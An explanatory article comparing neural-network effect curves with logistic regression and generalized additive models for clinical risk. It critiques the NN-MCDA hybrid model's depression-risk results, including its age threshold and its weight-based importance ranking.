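# Neural networks that show each risk factor's effect: clinical risk curves compared with logistic regression and generalized additive models

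## How a risk model gives each attribute an effect curve

A clinical prediction model is a formula that estimates the probability that a patient has a disease, or will develop one, from known facts about the patient. Doctors use the estimate to help decide who should have an operation, a referral or another test. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Women whose estimated risk is above 10%, a common threshold, are candidates for more extensive surgery. Surgeons who adopt this threshold accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for every malignant tumour they treat that way. Statisticians have traditionally built such models by regression, but researchers increasingly use neural networks,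 which are formulas with many adjustable numbers that a computer tunes to the records of past patients.

An ordinary neural network estimates risk without showing how much any one attribute, such as age or systolic blood pressure, contributed to it. Some researchers therefore build networks whose structure lets a reader plot each attribute's contribution to the risk score against the attribute's value. The resulting effect curve is also known as a shape function, a marginal value function or a partial response. A doctor can check whether the curve for age rises steadily, flattens or dips, and object if it looks wrong. Two older statistical methods, logistic regression and the generalized additive model, also produce effect curves, so a neural network may not be necessary for this.

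### Adding contributions on the log-odds scale

Percentages are awkward to add. If old age added 40 points to everyone's risk and high blood pressure another 30, a patient who started at 35% would end up at 105%. Logistic regression, the standard method in medicine for outcomes that either happen or don't, avoids this by adding contributions on a different scale. For a risk p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. A risk of 10% has log-odds of about −2.2, and 90% has +2.2. Log-odds can take any value at all, and a value L always converts back into a risk between 0 and 1:

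p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds are a weighted sum of the attributes:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Each x is the value of one attribute, and the fitting procedure chooses the coefficients β so that the predicted risks match the patients' actual outcomes as closely as possible. A coefficient is the change in log-odds for one more unit of the attribute. Adding β to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^β, which medical papers report as the odds ratio. If the coefficient for age is 0.05 per year, each extra year multiplies the odds by e^0.05, or about 1.05, and ten extra years multiply them by e^0.5, or about 1.65. The factor is the same from 40 to 50 as from 80 to 90, so the effect curve for age is a straight line on the log-odds scale.

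### Logistic regression can bend

The line is straight only because the analyst entered age untransformed. The analyst can also enter age squared as an additional input. The fitting procedure doesn't change, but the two terms together trace a parabola, which can fall and then rise. This is the simplest of several ways to fit a curved effect with logistic regression.

Fractional polynomials extend the idea to a wider set of powers. Ma, Dhiman and colleagues (2023), in *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression*, list the usual eight: −2, −1, −0.5, the logarithm, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. A selection procedure searches for the combination that fits best and compares it with a straight line. Ullmann, Heinze and colleagues (2025) point out in *A categorization of performance measures for estimated non-linear associations* that any such function covers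 the whole range of the attribute at once. A bend needed to fit the oldest patients can therefore also move the curve for the youngest.

To fit a spline, the analyst divides the attribute's range at a few points called knots and fits a separate polynomial between each pair of neighbouring knots, making the pieces join smoothly. Cubic pieces often fit badly at the two ends of the range, where there are few patients, so a restricted cubic spline is a straight line before the first knot and after the last. Three to five knots are often enough. Splines add coefficients to estimate. In *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* (2026), one logistic regression on seriously ill hospital patients has four-knot splines for eight measurements. Each spline takes three coefficients, so the splines take 24, and seven straight-line terms and three yes-or-no disease indicators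 bring the total to 34.

Few medical researchers check for bends or allow them. Ma and colleagues collected 118 studies from July 2020 that developed a logistic regression for a clinical outcome. In 100 of them, the researchers reported neither checking whether effects were straight lines nor using a method that allowed bends. Of those 100, 38 treated every continuous attribute as a straight line, and the other 62 cut at least one into categories, usually two. Cutting blood pressure into "high" and "low" turns its effect curve into a single step, so two patients with almost the same blood pressure get different risks if the cut falls between them, while everyone on the same side gets the same risk. Only ten of the 118 final models contained a term that let an effect curve bend. Lack of data is probably part of the reason. The median study had about four patients with the outcome for every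 coefficient considered, and Ma and colleagues accept that checking for bends is hard with so few.

A recent review of infection models, *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection*, still lists the straight-line assumption among the inherent limitations of logistic regression, with age and serum albumin as examples. That is how people use logistic regression, but it can also fit curves with splines. If a neural network beats the straight-line version, its whole gain may come from curves that a few splines would have captured, so a fair comparison has to specify which version it used. There is some reason to expect small gaps when the comparison is fair. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that, given minor preprocessing, it is often difficult to beat logistic regression at all on tables of meaningful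 measurements. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a broad review of the field, also finds no consistent advantage for machine learning over well-specified statistical models.

### Generalized additive models

In logistic regression with splines, the analyst decides in advance where and how much each curve may bend. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, proposed leaving that to the data. Their model, the GAM, replaces each product βx with a smooth function of unspecified shape:

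log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Each f is an effect curve. Logistic regression with straight-line effects is the special case in which every f(x) equals βx, and logistic regression with flexible splines is already close to a GAM. Yuan-chin Ivan Chang (2026) explains why this form is easy to read in *Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification*. If an attribute changes from a to b while the others stay fixed, the log-odds change by f(b) − f(a), whatever the values of the others. One plot per attribute therefore shows its full effect in the model.

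Each curve needs some smoothing, because a curve free to take any shape could pass through every patient in the data, with a predicted risk of 100% for those who had the outcome and 0% for those who didn't. Hastie and Tibshirani estimated each point of a curve from the patients with nearby values. A narrow neighbourhood gives a jagged curve that reproduces chance variation, while one that includes all the patients gives a straight line and misses any real bend. Later software more often starts with a flexible curve and subtracts a penalty for wiggliness from the measure of fit. *Fast stable direct fitting and smoothness selection for Generalized Additive Models* (2007) gives the typical penalty as ∫ f″(x)² dx, the squared second derivative added up over the range. A straight line has a second derivative of zero and so incurs no penalty. The heavier the weight on the penalty, the closer the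 GAM comes to ordinary logistic regression. *Bayesian views of generalized additive modelling* (2019) distinguishes two classes of method for setting that weight. Software can minimize an estimate of prediction error, or it can treat the curves as random quantities and maximize a likelihood.

The height of a curve needs a convention as well. If a patient's age contributes +0.8 and her blood pressure +0.4, raising the whole age curve by 1 and lowering the whole blood pressure curve by 1 changes the contributions to +1.8 and −0.6. The sum is still 1.2, and every other patient's sum is also unchanged, so no data could favour one version over the other. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, use this shift as their simplest example of curves that the predictions don't determine. The standard remedy is centring, in which the software shifts each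 curve until its average over the patients in the data is zero, and adjusts the constant β₀ to compensate. A contribution of +0.8 then means 0.8 above the average contribution of age in that dataset. If the same relationship were fitted in a nursing home, an 80-year-old's contribution would be lower because the average resident is older. Centring fixes only the height of each curve, and when attributes are closely related, different shapes can also give nearly the same predictions.

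Because the formula adds separate curves, it can't represent an interaction, where the effect of one attribute depends on the value of another. For example, low albumin might raise the log-odds a lot in old patients and hardly at all in young ones. An age curve plus an albumin curve can't reproduce that, because the albumin curve has to add the same amount at every age. If the model leaves out an interaction, the separate curves may absorb part of it and mislead the reader, as Chang warns. The usual extension adds a surface f(x₁, x₂) for selected pairs of attributes, since the number of pairs grows quickly and 22 attributes already make 231. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026), a study of heart transplant patients, used 22 clinical attributes in an explainable boosting machine, a GAM whose curves consist of many small decision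 trees. The model had 42 terms, 20 of which were pairwise surfaces, while a plain GAM on the same attributes had 22 terms. When a model like that predicts better than a plain GAM, the surfaces may be the reason, and a surface is much harder to take in at a glance than a curve.

Neural networks can be used in this family in several ways. In a hybrid model, researchers add a set of effect curves to the output of an unrestricted network that receives the same attributes, so the network can model part of an attribute's effect that its curve doesn't show. In a neural additive model, each attribute has its own small network whose output is the effect curve, so the model is a GAM with curves produced by neural networks. Researchers can also train an ordinary network first and extract the curves afterwards. In the heart transplant study, they extracted curves from several types of model and got straight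 lines from a logistic regression, as expected, and bent ones from a neural network.

### One patient, worked through

Suppose a model has a constant of −3.0, and a patient's age contributes +0.8, her blood pressure +0.4 and her other attributes zero. Her log-odds are −3.0 + 0.8 + 0.4 = −1.8, and her risk is 1/(1 + e^1.8), or 14.2%. If her age contributed zero, which is the average contribution after centring, her log-odds would be −2.6 and her risk 6.9%. The +0.8 on the age curve therefore adds about seven percentage points to this patient's risk, but it can add a different amount for a patient whose other attributes contribute differently.

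That reading is wrong for almost every other patient. For example, if a patient's other attributes give him a 50% risk, his log-odds are 0, and the same +0.8 increases his risk to 69%, or by 19 percentage points.

| Risk without the age term | Risk after adding +0.8 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2.2% | +1.2 |
| 6.9% | 14.2% | +7.3 |
| 50.0% | 69.0% | +19.0 |
| 90.0% | 95.2% | +5.2 |

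The odds ratio is the same in every row (e^0.8, or about 2.2), but the change in absolute risk differs, and decision thresholds are set in absolute risk. With a threshold of 10%, the +0.8 moves the patient in the second row above it and leaves the patient in the first row far below. This happens even though the model has no interactions. Each attribute's contribution to the log-odds is independent of the others, but the resulting change in percentage risk depends on them. A doctor who reads heights off an effect curve therefore has to convert them to percentages for each patient.

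### What the usual scores measure

Papers that compare risk models mostly report one or more of three kinds of score. The commonest is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick at random one patient who had the outcome and one who didn't: the AUC is the probability that the model assigned the higher risk to the one who had it. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. (For survival models, which predict when something happens, the corresponding figure is the C-index.)

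AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, even though no woman would then reach the threshold for the extensive operation. Chang argues from theory that the true log-odds give the best possible AUC, as does any score that ranks patients in the same order, so a GAM can beat straight-line logistic regression on AUC only where the straight lines rank patients in the wrong order. With a single attribute, such as age, every curve that rises throughout ranks patients identically and has the same AUC, whether it is a straight line or nearly flat for decades and then nearly vertical. With several attributes, the shapes of the curves affect AUC only if they change the ranking.

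Average precision also measures how well a model ranks patients, and researchers like it for rare outcomes. To calculate it, they sort patients from highest to lowest predicted risk. For each patient who had the outcome, they find the share of patients up to and including that one who had it, then average those shares. The result approximates the area under the precision-recall curve. *Deep Learning for Epidemiologists* (2022) explains that this area ranges from the frequency of the outcome for a useless model to 1 for a perfect one, so if 2% of patients die, a useless model scores about 0.02. It recommends average precision when one outcome is much rarer than the other. Van Calster and colleagues object that the score has no clear interpretation, depends on how common the outcome is, and ignores patients the model correctly places at low risk. Their objection is weakest when two models are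 tested on the same patients, since the outcome is equally common for both, and stronger when scores come from different hospitals, where its frequency may differ.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, and a model can rank patients well without it. In a later group of 894 women, ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. Van Calster and colleagues describe four levels of calibration. The lowest requires the average predicted risk to match the overall frequency. The second also requires that the risks are neither too extreme nor too moderate on average. At the third level, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome, and the same holds for every other predicted value. The highest level, strong calibration, requires correct risks for every combination of attribute values, which Van Calster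 and colleagues consider practically unachievable.

None of these scores measures whether an effect curve is right, because they are calculated only from the final risks and the outcomes. A model that splits our patient's 1.2 into +0.2 for age and +1.0 for blood pressure gives her the same 14.2%. If it also keeps every other patient's total the same, its AUC, average precision and calibration don't change either. Even strong calibration would fix only the sum of the contributions. This happens with real data, at least approximately. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) fitted several GAMs of similar accuracy to records of criminal defendants in Florida. One showed no effect of length of stay on the risk of reoffending, while another showed the risk rising strongly with length of stay.

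Using the wrong shape for an effect can also make little difference to a model's predictions. In *A Disease-specific Retinal Aging Biomarker for Predicting Progression* (2026), a survival study of an eye disease, a statistical test gave modest evidence that one attribute's effect was curved (p = 0.025). Yet replacing straight lines with restricted cubic splines changed the C-index on new patients by at most 0.005. The researchers kept the straight lines, which seems reasonable for a model meant to predict but would be a strange choice for anyone who wanted to know the effect's shape.

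### Three questions to keep apart

Ullmann and colleagues distinguish predictive, descriptive and explanatory modelling. When a model produces effect curves, the aim in predictive modelling is for the model to predict accurately. In descriptive modelling, the aim is for each curve to match the relationship in the data. In explanatory modelling, the aim is for the curve to show a causal effect, meaning what would happen if someone changed the patient's value.

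AUC, average precision and calibration each measure part of how well a model predicts. It is harder to check directly whether an effect curve matches the true pattern, because researchers know the true curve only when they have simulated the data. They can then measure the distance between the estimate f̂ and the truth f, for example as ∫ |f̂(x) − f(x)| dx. There is no single correct distance. Researchers may give more weight to values that many patients have, or compare slopes instead of heights. In one example from Ullmann and colleagues, the wiggliest of five estimates is the most accurate in height, because it stays close to the true curve, but the least accurate in slope, because it keeps rising and falling where the true curve doesn't. Slope matters to a doctor who wants to know at which blood pressure the risk starts to climb. With real patients, researchers can use the same formulas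 to measure how much two estimated curves differ, but not to tell which one is wrong.

An effect curve shows how the predicted risk changes with a value, which may differ from how treatment would change the patient's actual risk. Suppose the blood pressure curve is at +0.4 for our patient and at 0 for a systolic pressure of 130. Entering 130 into the model lowers her predicted risk from 14.2% to 10.0%. A drug that brought her pressure down to 130 might not lower her risk by the same four points, because the patients in the data who had that pressure may have been fitter or better treated in ways the model doesn't include, and the drug changes none of that. Better predictions or a curve that matched the data's pattern exactly wouldn't help, because the pattern itself mixes the effect of blood pressure with everything that goes along with it.

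It is easy to mistake a pattern in the data for an effect. Chang, for instance, writes that the turning points of a GAM's curves provide "actionable information for clinical threshold-setting or drug dosing". A turning point may well help a hospital decide which patients to flag, since flagging needs only a good prediction. But a dose is an intervention, so choosing one requires evidence about patients whose levels a doctor changed, or at least an analysis that adjusts for other causes of the outcome.

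## Depression in older adults: polynomial curves beside a neural network

*A hybrid machine learning framework for analyzing human decision making through learning preferences* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that gives each attribute a polynomial effect curve and adds the curves to the output of an ordinary neural network. The researchers called it neural network-based multiple criteria decision aiding (NN-MCDA) and tried it on university reputations, bank telemarketing and the risk of depression among older Americans. A journal version appeared in *Omega* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), but the formulas, curves and scores below come from the 2019 preprint.

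### Effect curves from decision analysis

Multiple criteria decision aiding is a branch of operational research that helps people compare options on several criteria. Someone choosing between flats, for example, may care about rent, size and distance from work. Analysts give each criterion a curve, called the marginal value function, which turns a rent or a size into a number of points. The person should then prefer the flat with the most total points. Few people could draw these curves themselves, but most can say which of two flats they would rather have. A method called UTA uses such preferences to search for curves whose total points rank the flats in the order the person gave.

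The original UTA curves consist of straight segments. In *UTA-poly and UTA-splines*, Sobrie, Gillis and colleagues (2016) argue for polynomials with an example of four options scored from 0 to 100 on two criteria. The options with scores (100, 0) and (0, 100) tie for first place, followed by (25, 75) and then (75, 25). If each curve is a single straight line, the tie forces the two criteria to count equally, so all four options get 0.5 points. Cubic curves give 0.5, 0.5, 0.46 and 0.33, which is the right order. More segments would also solve this example, but the analyst has to decide in advance where they meet, and the slope changes abruptly at those points, which may mean nothing to the person whose preferences the curve describes.

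Sobrie and colleagues kept two restrictions from UTA. Each curve can only rise or only fall, and each is zero at the worst value of its criterion, with the heights at the best values adding up to 1. A criterion's weight is therefore the difference in score between its worst and best values. Guo and colleagues dropped the first restriction because they wanted curves that could fall and then rise. They also dropped the second by letting the polynomial coefficients take any size, so the weights no longer have that meaning.

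They kept the vocabulary of preferences and even describe the depression results as "patterns in human decision behavior", although nobody in the depression data makes a decision. The outcome is a questionnaire score, and NN-MCDA is used here as an ordinary risk model.

### The score and its two parts

NN-MCDA gives each person a score:

U(x) = α [w₁v₁(x₁) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)] + (1 − α) f(x₁, …, xₙ)

As in logistic regression, U is on the log-odds scale. The curve for attribute j is a polynomial of some degree D, which was 3 in the depression study:

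vⱼ(x) = pⱼ₁x + pⱼ₂x² + … + pⱼDx^D

Each attribute also has a positive weight wⱼ. The function f is a multilayer perceptron, the standard type of neural network. Each of its units takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. Since a unit can combine all the attributes, f can express interactions between any number of them. Guo and colleagues prove that if the units passed on negative results instead of replacing them with zero, the model would reduce to separate curves.

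As in any hybrid model, the network can absorb some of an attribute's own effect along with its interactions.

Training adjusts the coefficients, the weights, the network and α together, in small steps that reduce the mean squared error. This is the average of (P − y)², where P is the predicted probability and y is 1 for people with the outcome and 0 for the rest. Logistic regression software normally maximizes the likelihood, but both measures favor correct probabilities, so using squared error is not a weakness in itself. Guo and colleagues contrast training all the parts together with an ensemble, in which researchers train two models separately and combine their predictions. In NN-MCDA, a change in the network alters what is left for the curves to explain, and vice versa.

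The trade-off coefficient α lies between 0 and 1, and Guo and colleagues treat its final value as a measure of how complex the data are. They take a value close to 0 to mean that the attributes interact strongly, and they recommend a simpler additive model when the value is close to 1. They propose that analysts offer the decision maker an unrestricted network when α is 0.1 or below, and treat the additive model as sufficient when it is 0.9 or above.

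The predictions don't determine α, however. Write F for the weighted sum of the curves and suppose that training ends with α = 0.4. Halving all the curves and tripling the network's output allows α to be 0.8 instead:

0.4F + 0.6f = 0.8(F/2) + 0.2(3f)

Both versions give every person the same score, and so would a version with any other α strictly between 0 and 1, because the polynomial coefficients and the network's last layer can be rescaled to compensate. The squared error is therefore the same for all of them. A penalty on the size of the coefficients could distinguish between them, but Guo and colleagues suggest penalties only as an extension. The trained α thus depends partly on the starting values and the optimization steps, so the cut-offs at 0.1 and 0.9 have no fixed meaning.

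### What the simulations tested

Guo and colleagues first tested NN-MCDA on simulated data. They generated 250 options, each with three or five attributes between 0 and 1, and calculated each option's score from curves they had chosen. The models had to predict which of two options had the higher score, and 250 options make 31,125 pairs. In the first and simplest dataset, the score was a plain sum of the attributes plus noise. In the second, it was a sum of cubic curves with an interaction for every pair of attributes. In the third, the curves had degree 15, and every possible combination of attributes interacted.

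These are the average test AUCs for three attributes, with 80% of the pairs used for training and cubic terms in every model:

| Data | NN-MCDA | Plain network | GAM | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines, no interactions | 0.981 | 0.989 | 0.982 | 0.941 |
| Cubic curves, pairwise interactions | 0.765 | 0.801 | 0.681 | 0.637 |
| Degree-15 curves, all interactions | 0.656 | 0.721 | 0.572 | 0.565 |

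NN-MCDA clearly outperformed the GAM on the two datasets with interactions and did not outperform it on the one without. This would be expected if the advantage came from the network's handling of interactions. Guo and colleagues didn't include a GAM with pairwise surfaces, which would have been the natural comparison. The plain network outperformed NN-MCDA on all three datasets.

The linear regression was a weak baseline. The true relationship in the first dataset is linear, yet the regression scored only 0.900, while a linear support vector machine, which also ranks by a weighted sum, scored 0.998. The published recipe for the data also seems to contain a mistake, because it gives the noise a standard deviation of 1, while the sum of three such attributes has a standard deviation of only 0.5. With that much noise, even the true curves would reach an AUC of only about 0.7, so the actual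 noise must have been far smaller.

Raising the polynomial degree helped most at low degrees. In the second dataset, with 70% of the pairs for training, NN-MCDA's AUC rose from 0.753 at degree 1 to 0.775 at degree 3, and then only to 0.778 at degree 10. Guo and colleagues concluded that degree 3 is enough for all three datasets, given that computing time grows with the degree. This is less clear for the hardest data, where, with three attributes, going from degree 3 to degree 10 still added 0.015 to 0.037, depending on the size of the training set, compared with 0.041 to 0.066 for going from degree 1 to degree 3. These figures measure only prediction, and a model with an unrestricted network can predict well even when the degree of its curves is too low, because the network fits what the curves miss.

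In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues fixed α at 20 different values between 0 and 1 and trained the model for 250 steps each time. On the straight-line data, AUC tended to rise with α and was best between 0.8 and 1. On the more complex data, it tended to fall as α rose. They took this as a reason to learn α during training. The value of α limits what the model can express only at 0 and 1, where one part drops out. Every value in between allows the same set of predictions, so the differences between, say, 0.3 and 0.7 must come from training. A part of the model with a small multiplier has little influence on the error and changes slowly, so after 250 steps a low α favours the network and a high α favours the curves.

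Only the third experiment tests whether the curves are right. Guo and colleagues generated data from four sets of three known curves, fitted a cubic NN-MCDA to each, and plotted the estimated curves against the true ones.

When the true curves were straight lines, both NN-MCDA and linear regression recovered them. When the curves were cubic and the attributes interacted in pairs, NN-MCDA recovered every change of direction and the right curvature for two of the three attributes, while linear regression gave two of the three the wrong direction. The third test used a degree-15 polynomial, an S-shaped curve and an exponential, without interactions. NN-MCDA reproduced their main features, but both models missed the inflexion point of the S-shaped curve, where its slope stops increasing and starts to decrease. A cubic can have an inflexion point, so a low polynomial degree doesn't explain this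 error. When interactions were added to the same three curves, NN-MCDA no longer captured them fully but was still closer than linear regression.

Guo and colleagues compared the estimated and true curves by looking at plots, without measuring the distance between them. They compared NN-MCDA only with linear regression, which gave straight or nearly straight estimates and was bound to do badly on curves that change direction. A GAM would have been a much more informative comparison, especially on the third set, where the true score is a sum of separate curves, exactly the form a GAM assumes. The experiment shows that NN-MCDA can find the rough shape of a simple curve, but it does not justify trusting NN-MCDA's curves over a GAM's, as Guo and colleagues later did with the depression data.

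### Who counts as depressed

The data come from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey that represents American adults aged 51 and over. Guo and colleagues used 17,696 people from the 2014 round and five attributes:

- age, from 18 to 104, with very few people under 45 or over 93
- years of education, with 18 as the maximum
- the length of the person's longest marriage, up to 74.2 years
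- medical spending out of their own pocket over the previous two years
- body mass index (BMI)

The outcome was a score on the Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression scale (CES-D). Guo and colleagues describe the original 20-item version, but their scores run from 0 to 8, the range of the survey's shorter form. *Risk of depression after new-onset dementia or cognitive impairment*, which uses data from the same survey, lists the shorter form's eight yes-or-no questions. They ask whether, during the past week, the person felt depressed, felt sad, felt lonely, found everything an effort, slept restlessly, could not get going, was happy, and enjoyed life. Each answer that suggests depression adds one point.

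Guo and colleagues counted everyone with at least one point as at risk of depression, so a week of restless sleep was enough. This rule put 9,816 people, or 55% of the sample, in the at-risk group. Other researchers who use this survey commonly require three points. *The longitudinal relations between physical activity, inflammation, and depression in the Health and Retirement Study* justifies that threshold because it corresponds to a score of 16 on the 20-item scale, and *Genetic susceptibility to depressive symptoms in middle-aged to older Americans* uses it to mark clinically meaningful symptoms. With stricter cut-offs, between about 10% and 20% of respondents over 50 in the same round would count as depressed.

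The cut-off changes what the curves describe. A model trained on a threshold of one mostly separates people with no complaints from people with a few, and poor sleep and tiredness can account for much of that difference. A rise in the BMI curve, for example, might reflect heavier people sleeping badly and have little to do with depression. Refitting the model with a threshold of three would have shown whether the curves keep their shape.

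### Prediction

Guo and colleagues trained each model on a random 90% of the sample, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 30 times. The average test AUC was 0.669 for NN-MCDA, 0.668 for a plain network, 0.613 for the GAM and 0.593 for logistic regression. NN-MCDA and the plain network performed about equally and clearly better than the two statistical models, but none of the four predicted well. Given one person with depression and one without, NN-MCDA assigns the higher risk to the wrong person about a third of the time. Guo and colleagues did not report calibration.

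The logistic regression probably included polynomial terms. In their university example, Guo and colleagues fitted it with polynomials of degree 1, 2 and 3, which gave test AUCs of 0.57, 0.63 and 0.65. Their depression plots also show curves for it, and they list it with an α of 1, as though it were NN-MCDA with the network switched off. If so, straight-line effects don't explain the 0.076 shortfall, and interactions are the obvious candidate.

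The logistic regression may also have been poorly fitted. Its AUC was 0.621 on the people it was trained on, 0.028 higher than on new people. A model with five cubic curves has only about 16 parameters, so with some 15,900 people in the training data, its AUC should be almost as high on new people. A GAM with pairwise surfaces and a carefully fitted logistic regression would have shown how much of the gap between the models was due to the network.

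Guo and colleagues interpret the final α of 0.393 as a sign that the attributes may interact. They mention that education might matter more among the younger old, who have more chances for social activity. The gap between the GAM and the two networks is better evidence for interactions than α is, since a model with a different α could make the same predictions.

They also gave the network extra attributes that have no curve. Adding gender and smoking raised the test AUC from 0.669 to 0.675. Also adding whether the person had received care at home and whether health problems limited their work raised it to 0.708. The curves for the original five attributes looked much the same after gender and smoking were added, which is some evidence that they are stable. But a good part of the larger model's accuracy now comes from attributes whose effects a doctor can't see.

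### The curves, and four rules for reading them

The three models that produce curves disagree about most of the attributes:

| Attribute | NN-MCDA | Logistic regression | GAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Below zero, then above it from 71.58 | Below zero, then above it from 95.83 | Similar pattern, crossing zero at about 90 |
| Education | Lower risk with more years | Lower risk with more years | Higher risk with more years |
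| Longest marriage | Lower risk with more years | Lower risk with more years | Higher risk with more years |
| Medical spending | Rises ever faster | Rises ever faster | Less stable, no direction reported |
| BMI | Rises ever faster | Rises ever faster | Less stable, no direction reported |

Guo and colleagues give four rules for interpreting such curves. One is that if a curve stays close to zero over the whole range, either the attribute is unimportant or the model has failed to capture its effect, and a doctor should decide which. Their example is room humidity in a model of flu. In a hybrid model, the neural network may instead be accounting for the effect.

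The next rule concerns turning points, where a curve stops falling and starts to rise, or the reverse. Turning points divide the range into stretches where the curve moves in a single direction, and an analyst can use these stretches to form groups. Another rule concerns curvature, which shows whether the contribution changes faster or more slowly as the value increases. Both rules are sound ways to describe a curve, provided enough people have values in the stretch being described.

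Few people had medical spending in the range that covers most of the plot. The average was $2,979 and the maximum was $232,255, so the average is just over 1% of the way along the axis. With a standard deviation of about $7,700, the great majority of people must be in the lowest tenth. Over most of the plot, the claim that risk grows ever faster with spending is therefore based on very few people with very large bills. The recorded minimum for BMI is 0, which is impossible for a living person, so some of the values are probably missing data entered as zeros.

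Guo and colleagues' remaining rule is that an attribute is positively associated with the outcome where its curve is above zero and negatively associated where it is below, and they take special interest in the point where the sign changes. In their example, the risk of depression doesn't increase with age until 71.58 and increases after that. This confuses the height of the curve with its slope, because a curve can be rising while it is still below zero. Under their own rule about turning points, the increase would start at the bottom of the dip.

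### Where the age curve starts to rise

The polynomials have no constant term, so they equal zero when the attribute's scaled value is zero. The age at which this happens depends on how Guo and colleagues scaled age. They don't report the scaling for the depression data, but they converted the university data to a range from 0 to 1. If they did the same here, age 18 became 0 and age 104 became 1. Both published thresholds fit this scaling, since 0.623 corresponds to 71.58 years and 0.905 to 95.83. Two arbitrary ages would both match a three-decimal value this closely only about once in 70 times, so they probably used this scaling.

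The age curve starts at zero at age 18, dips below zero, and returns to zero at 71.58, where age contributes the same amount as it does at 18. The curve begins to rise from its lowest point somewhere between those ages.

A quadratic gives a simple illustration. Take the curve

v(age) = k (age − 18)(age − 71.58)

with k positive. It is zero at 18 and at 71.58, and a parabola is lowest halfway between its zeros, at (18 + 71.58)/2, or 44.8 years. If k makes the lowest value −1, the contribution is −0.68 at 60, zero at 71.58 and +0.73 at 80. Between 45 and 71 it rises all the way, in exactly the years for which the published reading has no increase.

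The actual curve was a cubic, so its lowest point needn't be exactly halfway, but it must be close. Guo and colleagues describe the curve as convex, meaning that its slope increases throughout. If a cubic without a constant is convex from 18 to 104 and crosses zero at 71.58, its lowest point must be between about 43 and 49. Very few people in the sample were under 45, and the average age was 67. The NN-MCDA curve was therefore probably rising with age for nearly everyone in the data, and 71.58 was not a threshold.

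The comparison with the other models fails for the same reason. The logistic regression's 95.83 is only the age at which age contributes as much as it does at 18. Guo and colleagues call this figure unrealistic, which it would be if it marked the age at which depression begins to become more likely. By the quadratic illustration, the logistic regression's curve turns upwards at about 57. If the software centred the GAM's curve, its crossing at about 90 is the age at which the contribution passes its average.

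Guo and colleagues also mark the zero line as the level at which the predicted probability is 50%. This is correct for the total score, but it applies to a single curve only when the other curves and the network add up to zero, and their values differ from person to person.

### Choosing a curve because it looks right

Guo and colleagues chose among the three crossings for age by how plausible they were. They found 71.58 sensible because most adults younger than that could be enjoying retirement in fairly good health, and rejected the other two as inconsistent with earlier research. They dismissed the GAM's curves for education and marriage as counter-intuitive, "if not wrong".

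Doctors' expectations are useful here because a curve that contradicts decades of research may point to an error in the data. Someone who looked hard at the BMI plot might have asked about the zeros. But the goal was to learn how risk varies with age in more detail than the literature provides, and researchers learn little from a curve they accept because it matches what they already believed. The retirement story explains a change at age 71.58 that the curve probably doesn't contain, which shows how easily an explanation can be found.

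Plausibility is an even weaker guide here because age and length of marriage are linked. A person of 50 can't have been married for 45 years, so people with long marriages are mostly old. When two attributes are correlated like this, a model can shift part of the effect from one curve to the other with little loss of accuracy. The age curve also compares unusual groups. With the longest marriage held at 30 years, it compares people of 52 who married young with people of 85 whose marriages began late or ended early. The length of the longest marriage, which Guo and colleagues label marital status, also doesn't show whether the marriage still exists. A woman widowed last month after 50 years of marriage has the same value as a woman married for 50 years whose husband is alive. A GAM curve that rises with the length of marriage might therefore be an artefact or reflect bereavement, and we can't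 tell which from the plot or common sense.

Guo and colleagues could have checked the curves better in two ways. They had already trained every model 30 times on different random samples, so plotting all 30 age curves would have shown how much each model's curve varied between samples. They could also have kept the real people's ages and marriages, generated depression scores from known curves, and seen which model recovered those curves. This second check would have tested the GAM and NN-MCDA on the ages and marriages found in the real data, without relying on a prior opinion about when depression sets in.

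### Why the importance ranking is arbitrary

Guo and colleagues ranked the five attributes by their weights, scaled to add up to 1. BMI came first with 0.221 and medical spending second with 0.218, followed by length of marriage, education and age. From this they concluded that obesity and heavy expenses are the most important risk factors, and advised doctors to prioritize body weight and finances when assessing older adults.

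The weights can't support a ranking, because each one appears in the model only as part of the product wⱼvⱼ(xⱼ). For any positive number c,

(c wⱼ) × (vⱼ(xⱼ)/c) = wⱼvⱼ(xⱼ)

If an analyst doubles the weight of age and halves every coefficient in its polynomial, age contributes exactly what it did before to every person's score. No prediction changes, and neither does the AUC. Dividing the weights by their new total gives the last column:

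| Attribute | Published weight | Weight after doubling age's and halving its curve |
|---|---|---|
| BMI | 0.221 | 0.191 |
| Medical spending | 0.218 | 0.189 |
| Longest marriage | 0.208 | 0.180 |
| Education | 0.198 | 0.171 |
| Age | 0.155 | 0.268 |

Age moves from last place to first in a model that makes identical predictions. With other choices of c, any attribute could rank first. Making the weights add up to 1 doesn't prevent this, because it rescales all the weights together and each polynomial can still be rescaled separately. The published weights reflect where training happened to stop. So does the nearly equal importance that the regression gave to all five attributes, which Guo and colleagues found unintuitive.

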